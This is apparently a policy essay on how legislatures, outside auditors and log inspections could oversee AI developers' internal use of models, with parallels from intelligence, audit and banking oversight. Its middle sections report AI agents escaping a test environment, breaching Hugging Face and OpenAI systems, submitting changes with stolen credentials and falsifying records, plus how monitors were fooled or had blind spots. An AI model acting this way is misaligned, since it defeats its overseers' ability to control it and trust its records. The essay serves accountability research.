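Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee has nine members from both houses of Parliament, nominated by the prime minister and approved by Parliament. Under the Justice and Security Act 2013, the intelligence agencies must give the committee the information it asks for unless a minister refuses. It can examine past operations of significant national interest but generally cannot investigate ongoing ones. The prime minister receives each report first and can remove material that would damage the agencies' work.

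The committee also investigated the treatment of detainees after 2001. It read about 40,000 documents and in 2018 reported 232 cases in which British officers had supplied questions or intelligence to allies after they knew of or suspected mistreatment. It then ended the inquiry early because the government had restricted which officers it could question and what it could ask them, which left it, like the Senate, with too few witnesses.

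Control over publication can matter as much as access to information. The UK Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee sent a report on Russian interference to Prime Minister Boris Johnson in October 2019. He did not clear it before the general election that December, and it appeared only in July 2020, after a new committee had been formed. An AI developer would have similar control if it could hold a report back until after a product launch or share sale. A fixed deadline for objections would prevent this.

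### When the subject is a private company

Congress has much less routine power over a developer than over an intelligence agency, but a company has fewer constitutional grounds than an agency to resist a subpoena.

| Tool | Intelligence agency | Private AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to notify | The president must report covert actions | No general duty to tell Congress about internal use |
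| Budget | Congress can refuse money | Congress can affect only government contracts and subsidies |
| Subpoena | The president may claim executive privilege | The company has no executive privilege, but can delay and negotiate |
| Audit office | GAO has limited access | GAO has no general right to see the company's records |

The Hugging Face breach of July 2026 shows how oversight can depend on a victim raising the alarm. Hugging Face, which had its own security team and good reason to speak up, announced the intrusion on 16 July. Five days later, OpenAI acknowledged that its models were responsible. If an executive secretly altered the next model's training, there would be no such victim to report it.

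Rep. Casar's office (2026) published a letter of 10 August in which 29 House Democrats asked OpenAI to release the incident logs and answer 23 questions. They asked how often in the past year an internally used model had acted outside its permitted boundary, and which company systems would let such a model influence the training or testing of a later one. OpenAI should be able to answer the first of these from a complete internal use log.

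OpenAI replied a week after the deadline. Casar wrote back that the company had failed to release the logs and had mentioned earlier incidents in May and June without counting them. Mother Jones, whose parent company has sued OpenAI over copyright, reported in *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026) that OpenAI had provided some of the logs. Both accounts may be true, since Casar had asked for public release. The signatories belonged to the minority party and could not issue a subpoena.

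Republicans, who then held the majority, also questioned OpenAI. Senator Josh Hawley, who chaired a Senate subcommittee, opened an investigation in September and asked for documents by 1 October, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident*. OpenAI responded publicly by pointing to its own published report, according to Business Standard's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026). In a letter published by his office (2026), Democratic Senator Richard Blumenthal asked when OpenAI's board-level safety committee had learned of the breaches and whether the company had rejected any of the committee's recommendations. The answers would show how much influence the company's internal overseers have.

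Congress can subpoena AI developers when a committee chair wants to. In November 2025 Jim Jordan, the Republican chair of the House Judiciary Committee, subpoenaed OpenAI about its dealings with foreign governments over rules on online speech, according to Bloomberg Government's *Key House Republican Presses OpenAI’s CEO Over Foreign Rules* (2025). Chairs use this power to pursue their own priorities, which may have little to do with how developers use AI internally.

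A notification law would make Congress less dependent on alarms. In September 2026, ten House members from both parties wrote that the country could not rely on companies to choose which incidents they report, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Lawmakers Call for Swift Action on AI Safeguards*. Other notice requirements could follow the covert action rules. Presidents must report significant changes to an operation, and in deciding what is significant they must consider whether it needs wider authority or a lot more money. The law could similarly require a developer to report when it gives an internal model much wider permissions or far more computing power, or when it exempts anyone from logging.

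### Briefing members of every major party

*AI-Enabled Coups* proposes informing legislators from all major parties, which matters most when the danger comes from the government itself. If a head of state planned to misuse a developer's AI, some allies in the legislature would probably stay silent, but opponents who knew of the plan would have a strong motive to object. The paper also recommends that legislatures build their own technical expertise, which would help members understand what they were told.

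In the US, the majority party controls most committee business, so the minority's access needs legal protection. For example, in November 2026 Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, complained that its Republican chairman had excluded the committee from interviews with executives of the chipmaker Nvidia (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*). A law could give both parties the same briefings at the same time and let senior members from either party request the underlying records.

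Partisanship could still spoil the results. Members may exaggerate an incident at a company that supports their opponents or ignore one at a company that supports them. The detention study shows that a party can withdraw from an inquiry and dispute its findings. Publishing agreed facts separately from each party's conclusions would help a little.

Leaks are harder to control. The Constitution protects members from prosecution or lawsuits over what they say in official proceedings, so a member could read a developer's trade secrets aloud in a hearing and face only discipline by colleagues. Share traders could also profit from news of a powerful unreleased model. Most members do not need the experimental results or security details that would do the most damage if leaked. They could receive written summaries of capabilities, exemptions and incidents, while a small cleared staff with technical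 training reads the log. The staff should be able to take notes and consult outside experts under the same secrecy rules, because the Gang of Eight's experience suggests that briefings without notes or outside advice are a poor basis for oversight.

### The Congress taking office in January 2027

Democratic committee chairs will gain subpoena power when the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *Lawyer Up* (2026) warns companies that requests they could previously decline may return as subpoenas. Casar's unanswered questions are obvious candidates for subpoenas if a committee chair takes them up.

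Lau and colleagues report that Democrats and outside groups expect to examine how AI companies disclose safety incidents, along with chip exports to China and federal agencies' use of AI for surveillance. Maggie Hassan, who is likely to chair the Senate Homeland Security Committee, has advertised for investigators and an adviser on AI security and safety, according to the National Law Review's *Business Planning Regarding the Coming Congressional Investigations in 2027*. Those jobs are a better sign than speeches because Zegart found expertise most lacking. But lawmakers' statements in late November focused mostly on Nvidia and its chip sales, and the new majority has also promised extensive investigations of the Trump administration, so reviews of internal use logs will have to compete for the same staff.

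Congress has not decided who would conduct this oversight. House Democrats' leader, Hakeem Jeffries, declined in October to rule out a special committee on AI, but some incoming chairs have lobbied against one to protect their jurisdiction. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen, who wanted a joint committee of both houses, lost the Democratic leadership election to Chuck Schumer, who has not taken a position. A new bipartisan House caucus plans to assess AI incidents quickly and advise Congress, but a caucus is a voluntary group and cannot issue subpoenas. The Church Committee's example supports starting with a special committee that has a large staff and a deadline, then creating a permanent one.

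## Review by outside auditors and investigators

Private researchers have already read internal records that members of Congress could only request. The nonprofit METR led two reviews of such records in 2026, one of internal AI use at four developers and one of a single incident at OpenAI. The companies agreed to both, so the reviews are a fair test of how much outsiders can learn with a developer's consent.

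### A month of internal use at four developers

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot that produced METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR assessed whether, between 16 February and 16 March, AI agents working inside these companies could have started a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission.

Each company let METR test its most capable internal model and read the model's unedited reasoning. Each also supplied non-public information about the model's abilities, the pace of progress, and how staff used and monitored AI. METR collected some of this through a questionnaire, so it partly relied on the companies' own descriptions. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* (2026) reports that METR documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted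 against their users' intentions. The incidents came from published documents, private reports by the companies, and METR's own tests.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises a more direct check at Anthropic. A METR researcher worked inside the company for weeks, playing the part of a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. A questionnaire would probably not have revealed how easy this was. But METR found that monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they could have read the researcher's notes, the nearest equivalent to a model's written reasoning. This finding is reassuring only while models still need to write down their plans.

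METR concluded that agents inside the four companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment. It did not think the agents could hide a large one from an active investigation or keep it running against a determined effort to shut it down. However, it expected sturdier rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months.

No company could veto the pilot's public report. METR sent the companies a draft a week before publication and made minor edits in response to their comments. METR had less freedom to publish in some other work. When it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that June, METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post.

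Each company could redact or anonymise any non-public information about itself. METR told readers about a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. It acknowledged that this judgment was subjective and that some interesting supporting details were removed without a note.

Any company could also withdraw silently at any point before it approved the release of its information. If five companies had started and the one with the worst results had left, the report would look the same as if only four had taken part. A company may not agree to an untested process unless it can withdraw, but METR could have reserved the right to name any company that did.

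METR depends on good working relationships with developers, and it said this had influenced both the silent exit option and its reluctance to contest redactions. It also said that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that mattered little to its assessment. It tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, so readers will have trouble finding out which of the four monitors its agents worst. Few auditors admit this much about their own restraint, and the admission helps readers judge the report.

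### Six days at OpenAI

The Hugging Face breach of July 2026 began when agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills escaped their isolated environment and coordinated with one another. About 700 agents took part. OpenAI did not find evidence of its own role until 20 July, a week after the attack ended.

OpenAI invited two METR researchers, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, and Ryan Greenblatt of the nonprofit Redwood Research to investigate. Their 91-page account, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), appeared on 26 August. They could study the logs only in OpenAI's offices, according to *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, a New York Times report carried by The Indian Express. OpenAI first gave them two days, from the evening of 29 July. When they pointed out gaps in the data in their drafts,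 it invited them back twice, for a total of six days.

On the first two visits, the team had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third, OpenAI added transcripts chosen by a simpler and broader rule, which covered any agent in the test that had used the main message board the agents coordinated through. That brought the total to about 1,300 transcripts, along with more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. Cotra told the Times that the team's view had "changed in big ways" over the six days and that the team understood how the agents organised themselves only on the last day. If OpenAI had held the researchers to the original two days, they would have published a thinner and partly mistaken account without knowing it.

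To estimate how much was still missing, the team picked 100 messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that produced each one. It estimated that the transcripts contained a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Any reviewer with two overlapping records could use the same method.

The records had other weaknesses. At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, contained entries that the agents had falsified, apparently as small tests. OpenAI did not copy the message board until 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the system that stored it. The team thought it unlikely that the agents had altered the messages but could not rule it out.

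### The terms OpenAI set

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test itself had encouraged the behaviour. OpenAI asked for the last question. This was reasonable because many of the test's tasks were impossible to complete honestly, but the answer could also shift some of the blame from the model to the test.

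OpenAI limited the review to the period from 26 June to 13 July. That excluded the unauthorised message boards that agents had used during training since May, and their break-in to OpenAI's own systems, which continued after 13 July. The investigators could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, its internal investigation or its planned fixes. They also agreed not to examine whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern.

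That last exclusion looks more significant in hindsight. When California sued OpenAI in November, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face breach one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. No court has yet tested that claim, and the outside investigators could not confirm or refute it.

In late July, just before the visits began, METR published its view of what a thorough investigation needs. The Decoder's summary allows a comparison.

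| What METR thought a full investigation needs | What OpenAI provided |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents |
| Complete transcripts of the relevant events | About 1,300 transcripts, most with small gaps |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | None; the origin of the behaviour in training was out of scope |
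| Weeks or months | Six days |

OpenAI said its own researchers could not use the unreleased model either, because the company had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. That was a sensible precaution, but it prevented the investigators from testing whether the model would do the same thing again or something worse.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report except a general description of the scope and terms. The investigators' private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. Citing intellectual property, OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so the team paraphrased others. The team also changed some of the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments on the draft. The investigators state at the front that, except where the report notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions. Readers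 have to trust the investigators on this, but redacted documents usually offer less assurance about what was removed.

METR took no fee, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000 over the six days. OpenAI also raised the team's rate limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute, which the investigators considered very helpful. The increase also shows how much they depended on OpenAI's cooperation, since the company could have slowed them down by leaving the limit unchanged.

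### The model as investigator

Three people had six days to review 1,300 transcripts, which often ran to many millions of tokens each. They could not read them all, so they gave much of the work to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. About 5% of the agents under investigation also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

The AI readers made serious mistakes. One overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and the team did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to accept the attackers' justifications, and Wijk called the AI analysis "very credulous". In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change under an innocent description, and the AI reader's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second AI reader then suggested that the first had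 made the episode sound too serious, partly because the other agents had approved it.

The investigators found no sign that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied to them, but they were not confident that they would have noticed if it had. They also argued, correctly, that nobody could have done a similar investigation in six days without AI, but OpenAI had set that time limit. With two months, the investigators could have checked far more of the analysis by hand and perhaps repeated it with another company's model.

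### Critics and the precedent

Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research and was close to the investigation, told the Times that it had covered only a small part of what happened, "arguably not even the most important parts". He thought the agents' breach of OpenAI's own infrastructure was probably more important for judging how serious the incident was and whether OpenAI was fixing the problem. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI employee who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, said that nuclear and aviation companies also care about their intellectual property, yet outsiders can get access to their systems.

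OpenAI published its own report on the same day, covering the whole two months. Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's report did not include the prompt researchers had given the agents. METR had not seen the report beforehand and could not check its claims, so the public has only OpenAI's account of the periods outside METR's scope.

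The investigators replied that the exercise set an excellent precedent. OpenAI had brought outsiders in while its own inquiry was still under way, answered their questions and handed over more data when they asked. In a footnote, the investigators added that they knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future. This had affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, although they stood by their conclusions.

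The investigators' argument has some force. Without the investigation, the public would have had only OpenAI's account and the one published by Hugging Face, which could not see the agents' reasoning. But companies also learn from a precedent which terms they can get. The terms of the next few agreements will be better evidence of the precedent's effect than the investigators' hopes are.

METR and Redwood also reviewed OpenAI's monitoring system from 21 July to 11 August, and published a summary in October. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, each organisation sent one researcher, with access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. They found several new weaknesses, one of which could have let agents keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI received a 61-page report. The public received a broad summary,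 and OpenAI could redact sensitive information from it. This time the reviewers could not independently disclose the redactions. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this.

In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November the company announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners but argued that the terms fell well short of the promise. None of the four would check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which is the basic task of an audit.

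Apollo's agreement is the most generous in some respects. Six people will work at OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask them to redact confidential material, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how redactions affect its conclusions. The terms on speaking to staff are weaker. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo can speak to. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it may say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something.

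An engineer who wanted to warn Apollo about a flag that switched off the safety filters would therefore have to do so with the company's knowledge. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI had also recently dismissed three safety researchers closely involved in the Hugging Face investigation, ostensibly for sharing information improperly during outside safety work. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, they are likely to make other employees more careful about talking to assessors.

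The other agreements are narrower. METR will study OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI acknowledged this was less than METR had proposed. Transluce has six weeks and cannot publish results about models that exist only inside the company. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that nobody had access to OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

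| Review in 2026 | Time | The company's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report (May) | One-month assessment period | Could redact its own information or leave silently, but not veto the report |
| Evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol (June) | Testing before release | Had to approve METR's post |
| Hugging Face investigation (August) | Six days on site | Could redact; investigators could say whether important material was missing |
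| OpenAI monitoring review (October) | Three weeks | Could redact; reviewers could not disclose the redactions |
| Apollo assessment (agreed in November) | Four months | Can request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |

Reviewers are getting more time, but their freedom to publish has not improved steadily. The terms depend on what each reviewer negotiated, which is an argument for setting minimum terms by law.

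### Four levels of assurance

These reviews differ so much that calling them all "independent assessments" is not very informative. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion. The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor has to trust the company.

| Level | Typical length | What auditors can use | What they may still miss |
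|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | A few weeks to a few months | Test access to versions of one system; selected documents and interviews | Differences between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| 2: moderate | Months | Samples of training and testing logs; records of computing use and past incidents; interviews across several departments | Problems outside the samples; sophisticated fraud |
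| 3: high | Several years | All models, detailed logs, safety-related internal messages; authority to examine any decision | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
| 4: very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs throughout the company; unannounced inspections; several separate audit teams | Entirely new methods of evasion |

An auditor working at the first level might report that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. An auditor at the third level might confirm from computing records that the company had not secretly run a large training project. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for advanced AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. In January 2026 they thought the third level might become feasible in early 2027 and the fourth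 in late 2027, if investment began soon.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report* fits the first level best. It covered whole companies, as a second-level audit should, but only for a single month, and it relied considerably on what the companies told METR. The Hugging Face investigation is harder to place because the investigators read raw records and questioned staff, as in a second-level audit, but had less time than even a typical first-level audit and could not look beyond one incident. Neither review justifies as much confidence as a second-level audit would, and neither compared the companies' conduct with a fixed standard.

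At the first two levels, auditors assume that the company is not actively deceiving them, so an executive who had exempted an account from logging to hide misuse could easily pass such an audit. Auditors expect to detect most concealment only at the third level, which Brundage and colleagues consider at least very difficult to achieve today.

They also describe a mistake they call portfolio blindness, in which auditors examine a company's best-behaved system and overlook a riskier one. An accurate audit of a developer's public model would reveal almost nothing about an unfiltered version that staff use. A reviewer of internal use should therefore first ask for a list of every model staff can run, and compare it with the models in the log.

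The paper estimates that a first-level audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, a second-level audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year, but it describes these figures as very uncertain. They may be too low for work that involves reading logs, since the Hugging Face team used about $400,000 of computing in six days on one incident. Still, several million dollars a year is a small expense for a company that earns billions.

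The paper's contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would have more work if developers adopted its recommendations. These contributors also know best where current reviews fall short. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that outside evaluators often get limited access, information and time.

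### Who chooses and pays the auditor

More access will not help if auditors are afraid to report what they find. In their 2013 paper *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan measured this effect in the Indian state of Gujarat.

Gujarat required heavily polluting factories to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions each year. Each factory chose its auditor, negotiated the price and paid the bill. Researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 factories to a new system for two years. They assigned auditors to these factories at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated a random share of the measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

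Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulate matter (soot and dust), but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, which suggests that auditors wrote down whatever number would pass. Auditors in the new system were about 80% less likely to report a violation as compliant. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time were more truthful under the new one, so hiring more honest people does not fully explain the difference. The factories responded by cutting their pollution modestly, by about 0.21 standard deviations on average.

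The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much of the benefit came from random assignment, central payment or repeat measurements. Pollution is also much easier to measure than the safety of an AI developer. An engineer can check a chimney reading by taking another, but two competent reviewers might honestly disagree about whether a model's behaviour was deceptive.

Even so, the FRONTIER Act's proposal resembles the old Gujarat system because developers would hire their own auditors and IVOs, although the IVOs would need a government licence. METR avoids part of this problem because it accepts no payment for any of its risk assessments, according to its *Featured Research*. But METR could lose the next year's access if it reports a problem, just as a Gujarat auditor who reported a violation could lose the next year's contract. METR's own remarks about working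 relationships suggest that the risk of losing access creates a similar pressure, though nothing suggests that METR has misreported anything.

A developer can also influence its assessor more directly. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion before choosing it as an assessor, and that Goodfire declined. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose financial relationships and to wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. They say someone other than the audited company must pay for third-level audits.

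A public body could adapt the Gujarat system for AI by collecting a fee from every large developer, assigning reviewers from a list of qualified organisations and paying them itself. Random assignment would be awkward at first because few organisations would qualify and their skills differ. The repeat checks would be easier to copy. A second team could re-examine a random fifth of the sessions that the first team had cleared. If the first team had knowingly cleared ten bad sessions, the chance that the second team's sample would include at least one is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%. A reviewer who knew this would have a strong reason to be honest, even if the developer had hired them.

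Reviewers also need to be able to speak about what they see. Under the confidentiality policy that METR (2026) described in February, its staff must not comment on AI companies on the basis of non-public information. Developers would be unlikely to give METR access without such a rule, but a METR researcher who noticed something alarming outside the agreed scope might have no one to tell except the company. A law could fix this by letting reviewers report serious concerns to a regulator in confidence, even if their contract forbids it.

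### Facebook's clean reports

In November 2011 Facebook settled FTC charges that it had deceived users about their privacy. The resulting order required an outside assessor to examine Facebook's privacy programme every two years for 20 years. Facebook chose and paid the assessor, the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC).

During this period, a researcher's personality quiz app collected data on up to 87 million Facebook users, most of whom had never used the app but were friends of someone who had. The researcher passed data to the political consulting firm Cambridge Analytica. Facebook learned about this from a newspaper in December 2015. PwC nevertheless concluded in its assessment for February 2015 to February 2017 that Facebook's privacy controls were working effectively enough to give reasonable assurance. The affair became a public scandal in March 2018, after journalists published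 a former Cambridge Analytica employee's account.

The design of the assessment was probably a bigger problem than PwC's conduct. In a 2018 paper on privacy "audits" under such orders, the lawyer Megan Gray explained that they were not audits in the usual sense. The company could describe its own controls, and the assessor could rely heavily on management's statements to judge whether they were adequate. An assessor working this way could confirm that Facebook had a procedure for reviewing apps without learning that a particular app had taken the data of tens of millions of people.

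In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay a $5 billion penalty and accept a stricter order from the Federal Trade Commission. The assessor now has to gather facts independently, take samples and run tests, and cannot rely primarily on management's statements. The commission can approve or remove the assessor, and Facebook may not mislead the assessor.

An AI law could borrow these terms almost unchanged. They would require an auditor to open sessions from the internal use log rather than accept a manager's description of how the company monitors its staff. They would also be hard to reconcile with the limits on what Apollo may publish from its conversations with employees. OpenAI has a fair interest in correcting misunderstandings, but it could do that by publishing a reply alongside the finding.

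### What closer attention did for banks

Developers may object that stricter review would slow them down. Banking offers some evidence on whether it would, because government supervisors have examined American banks continually for decades and give some banks much more attention than others.

Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser, in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (2020), used records of how Federal Reserve supervisors spent their time. Supervisors spend extra time on the largest banks in each of the Federal Reserve's 12 districts, so a bank that ranks among the top five in a district with few big banks may get more attention than a nearly identical bank in a district with many. Comparing such pairs let the economists separate the effect of attention from the effect of size.

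The banks that received more attention held less risky loans, had steadier results and were less affected when the industry did badly, but they did not grow more slowly or earn lower profits. Because the banks were not randomly assigned to districts, some hidden difference between them could explain part of the result. The study also compared more supervision with less, so it provides little evidence about the effect of introducing supervision where there was none, as would be the case at most AI developers.

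The finding weakens the claim that close review must be expensive for the company being reviewed. It is also the best evidence here for standing inspection, meaning regular review under a continuing right of access. Bank examiners, for example, return year after year, can demand records and can order a bank to change its practices. The Hugging Face investigators needed three visits to understand what they were looking at, and they had no authority to insist on the second or third.

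## Inspecting how intelligence agencies search their databases

The closest tested parallel to reading an AI developer's internal use log is the inspection of database searches at US intelligence agencies. Examining a bank's loans is only loosely similar. FBI employees search a powerful system for names, phone numbers and email addresses, and the system logs their searches. Justice Department lawyers from outside the FBI check the log and report violations to a court and to Congress. They have done this in some form since 2008, so there is a long record of what the checks caught and missed.

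### What counts as a search

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets US agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad without a warrant for each one. The agencies inevitably also collect messages from Americans in touch with those foreigners. The FBI receives only the part that relates to its own national security investigations, which covers about 3% of the targets.

A search, which the law calls a "query," retrieves material the FBI already holds and can bring up an American's private emails without a judge's approval. The fullest account of these searches is *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025), by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General (DOJ OIG).

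Each search has to pass three tests. The employee must be looking for foreign intelligence, must have specific facts that make it likely the search will find some, and must choose terms that avoid retrieving unrelated material. Some FBI employees failed the second test by running lists of names to see whether anything bad turned up.

Before searching for an American, an employee must now type out the supporting facts and get an FBI lawyer's approval, except in some emergencies. The system keeps the search term, the date, the employee's identity and the written reason. A developer could record the same things whenever someone starts a session with an unreleased model.

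### Who checks the log

Lawyers in the Justice Department's National Security Division receive logs from the FBI every week. A 2024 law required them to check, within 180 days, every search that the FBI had labelled as a search for an American. They check samples of the other searches. In one review they drew 498 at random from 45 field offices and seven headquarters units, and found four violations. If a log entry is unclear, they can email the employee who ran the search. They also visit field offices to interview staff and watch them use the system.

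The lawyers must report every violation to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, whose judges review the agencies' procedures each year. The lawyers also report violations to Congress. This reporting gives the FBI a strong reason to fix the violations, because it needs the court's approval to continue.

For the first several years the lawyers found no significant problems. From about 2016 they found more and more, and in 2018 the court ruled that the FBI's procedures, as staff were applying them, violated both the law and the Fourth Amendment. The lawyers later reported improper searches for people arrested during the 2020 protests, suspects in the January 2021 attack on the Capitol, members of Congress, and more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. The donors had no way of knowing about the searches, so finding them depended on someone reading the log rather than on complaints.

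### How the FBI changed its system

The FBI took four years to develop a working rule that employees give a written reason for their searches. Other agencies already had such a rule in 2018, when the court criticised the FBI for lacking one. In 2019 the FBI added the rule but let employees pick a reason from a menu. The court doubted that a menu choice explained anything, so in late 2021 the FBI made employees write the reason themselves. Reviewers then found that some employees had used workarounds to read their results without entering a reason, because the system asked for it only after running the search. In September 2023 the FBI moved the question to before the search. An AI developer could require a written reason before the search from the start.

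The FBI made several other changes in 2021 and 2022. Its systems had searched the Section 702 material by default, so many employees searched it without meaning to. From the summer of 2021 they had to opt in. FBI lawyers had to approve any large batch of searches run with a single action. All users had to take yearly training, and searches for politicians, journalists and religious figures needed special approval. The 2024 law made most of these policies legal requirements and also required prior approval for every search for an American.

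The changes came too close together for DOJ OIG to measure each one's effect, but the evidence that two of them worked is fairly clear. Searches dropped steeply soon after the opt-in began, and the court could see no other explanation. Batches had produced tens of thousands of improper searches from 2019 to 2021. After the FBI began requiring a lawyer's approval for every batch in September 2023, reviewers found only two batch searches that failed the three tests. Both changes made it harder to break the rules by accident, which probably helped more than reminding people of them.

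### How much of the fall is real

The table gives the number of searches for Americans, in years that run from December to November, with the failures that reviewers found.

| Year | Searches for Americans | Reviewers' findings |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 852,894 | 18% of an FBI audit sample failed the three tests |
| 2021 | 2,964,643 | 9.4% of the searches reviewed failed |
| 2022 | 119,383 | 3.1% failed |
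| 2023 | 57,094 | Several thousand violations across 2022 and 2023 |
| 2024 | 5,518 | 0.7% failed, from April 2024 to April 2025 |
| 2025 | 7,413 | Partly covered by the same review |

The 2021 figure is a poor starting point for measuring the decline in searches. According to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026), a staff report from a federal privacy watchdog, one user ran almost all of the searches in the first half of that year, in a few huge batches looking for possible American victims of a Russian cyberattack. Even measured from 2020, the decline was large, with searches falling by 86% by 2022.

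Some comparisons between years are misleading because the FBI changed how it counts searches. Just Security's *The Truth Behind Section 702 Query Statistics*, which argues for requiring warrants, points out that the FBI used to count every search and now publishes a lower figure that approximates the number of people it searched for. The old method gave up to 3.4 million searches in 2021 and about 200,000 in 2022. Comparing that 200,000 with the new method's 57,094 for 2023 gives a fall of 71%, but the fall is 52% when both years are counted the new way. The table uses the new method throughout, so the change in counting does not explain the fall it shows.

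The same effect explains why the Justice Department's lawyers reviewed 9,089 searches in the year after the 2024 law took effect, although the official count for a similar period is 5,518. The lawyers' figure includes repeated searches for the same term, and the two periods differ by several months. An AI developer's reports would need similar care, because a company could truthfully report a falling number of "users with unfiltered access" while each user ran far more sessions.

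The failure rates before 2024 are rough because reviewers visited different field offices each year and the pandemic restricted their visits. One person could also distort the results. From December 2023 to May 2024, 5.29% of the searches reviewed violated the rules, but the rate would have been 1.61% without one analyst who had misunderstood them.

The best evidence of improvement comes from the year in which the lawyers checked every labelled search. They found that 127 of the 9,089 searches broke some rule, and that 68 of those failed the three tests. Among these 68, there were 37 typing errors and 13 searches that omitted a limit that would have narrowed the results. Only 18 lacked enough facts to justify the search, which is the kind of failure that had worried the court. A government fact sheet, *Section 702 by the Numbers* (2026), later reported overall compliance of 98.9%.

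The American Prospect (2026) fairly objects that all this evidence comes from the government. DOJ OIG did not check individual searches and relied on the Justice Department's lawyers, who have no direct access to the FBI's systems and work largely from logs that the FBI generates. The figures are therefore good evidence about searches that staff logged and labelled correctly, but much weaker evidence about others.

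Some of the fall may also be in searches that employees should have run. Several officials worried that employees were avoiding such searches because of the paperwork, repeated questions from auditors and fear of what some called "FISA jail". No one the inspector general's staff interviewed admitted to being reluctant themselves. The penalties were milder than the nickname suggests. Of more than 800 cases the FBI had decided by November 2024, it found negligence in six, and those employees lost access until they had retrained.

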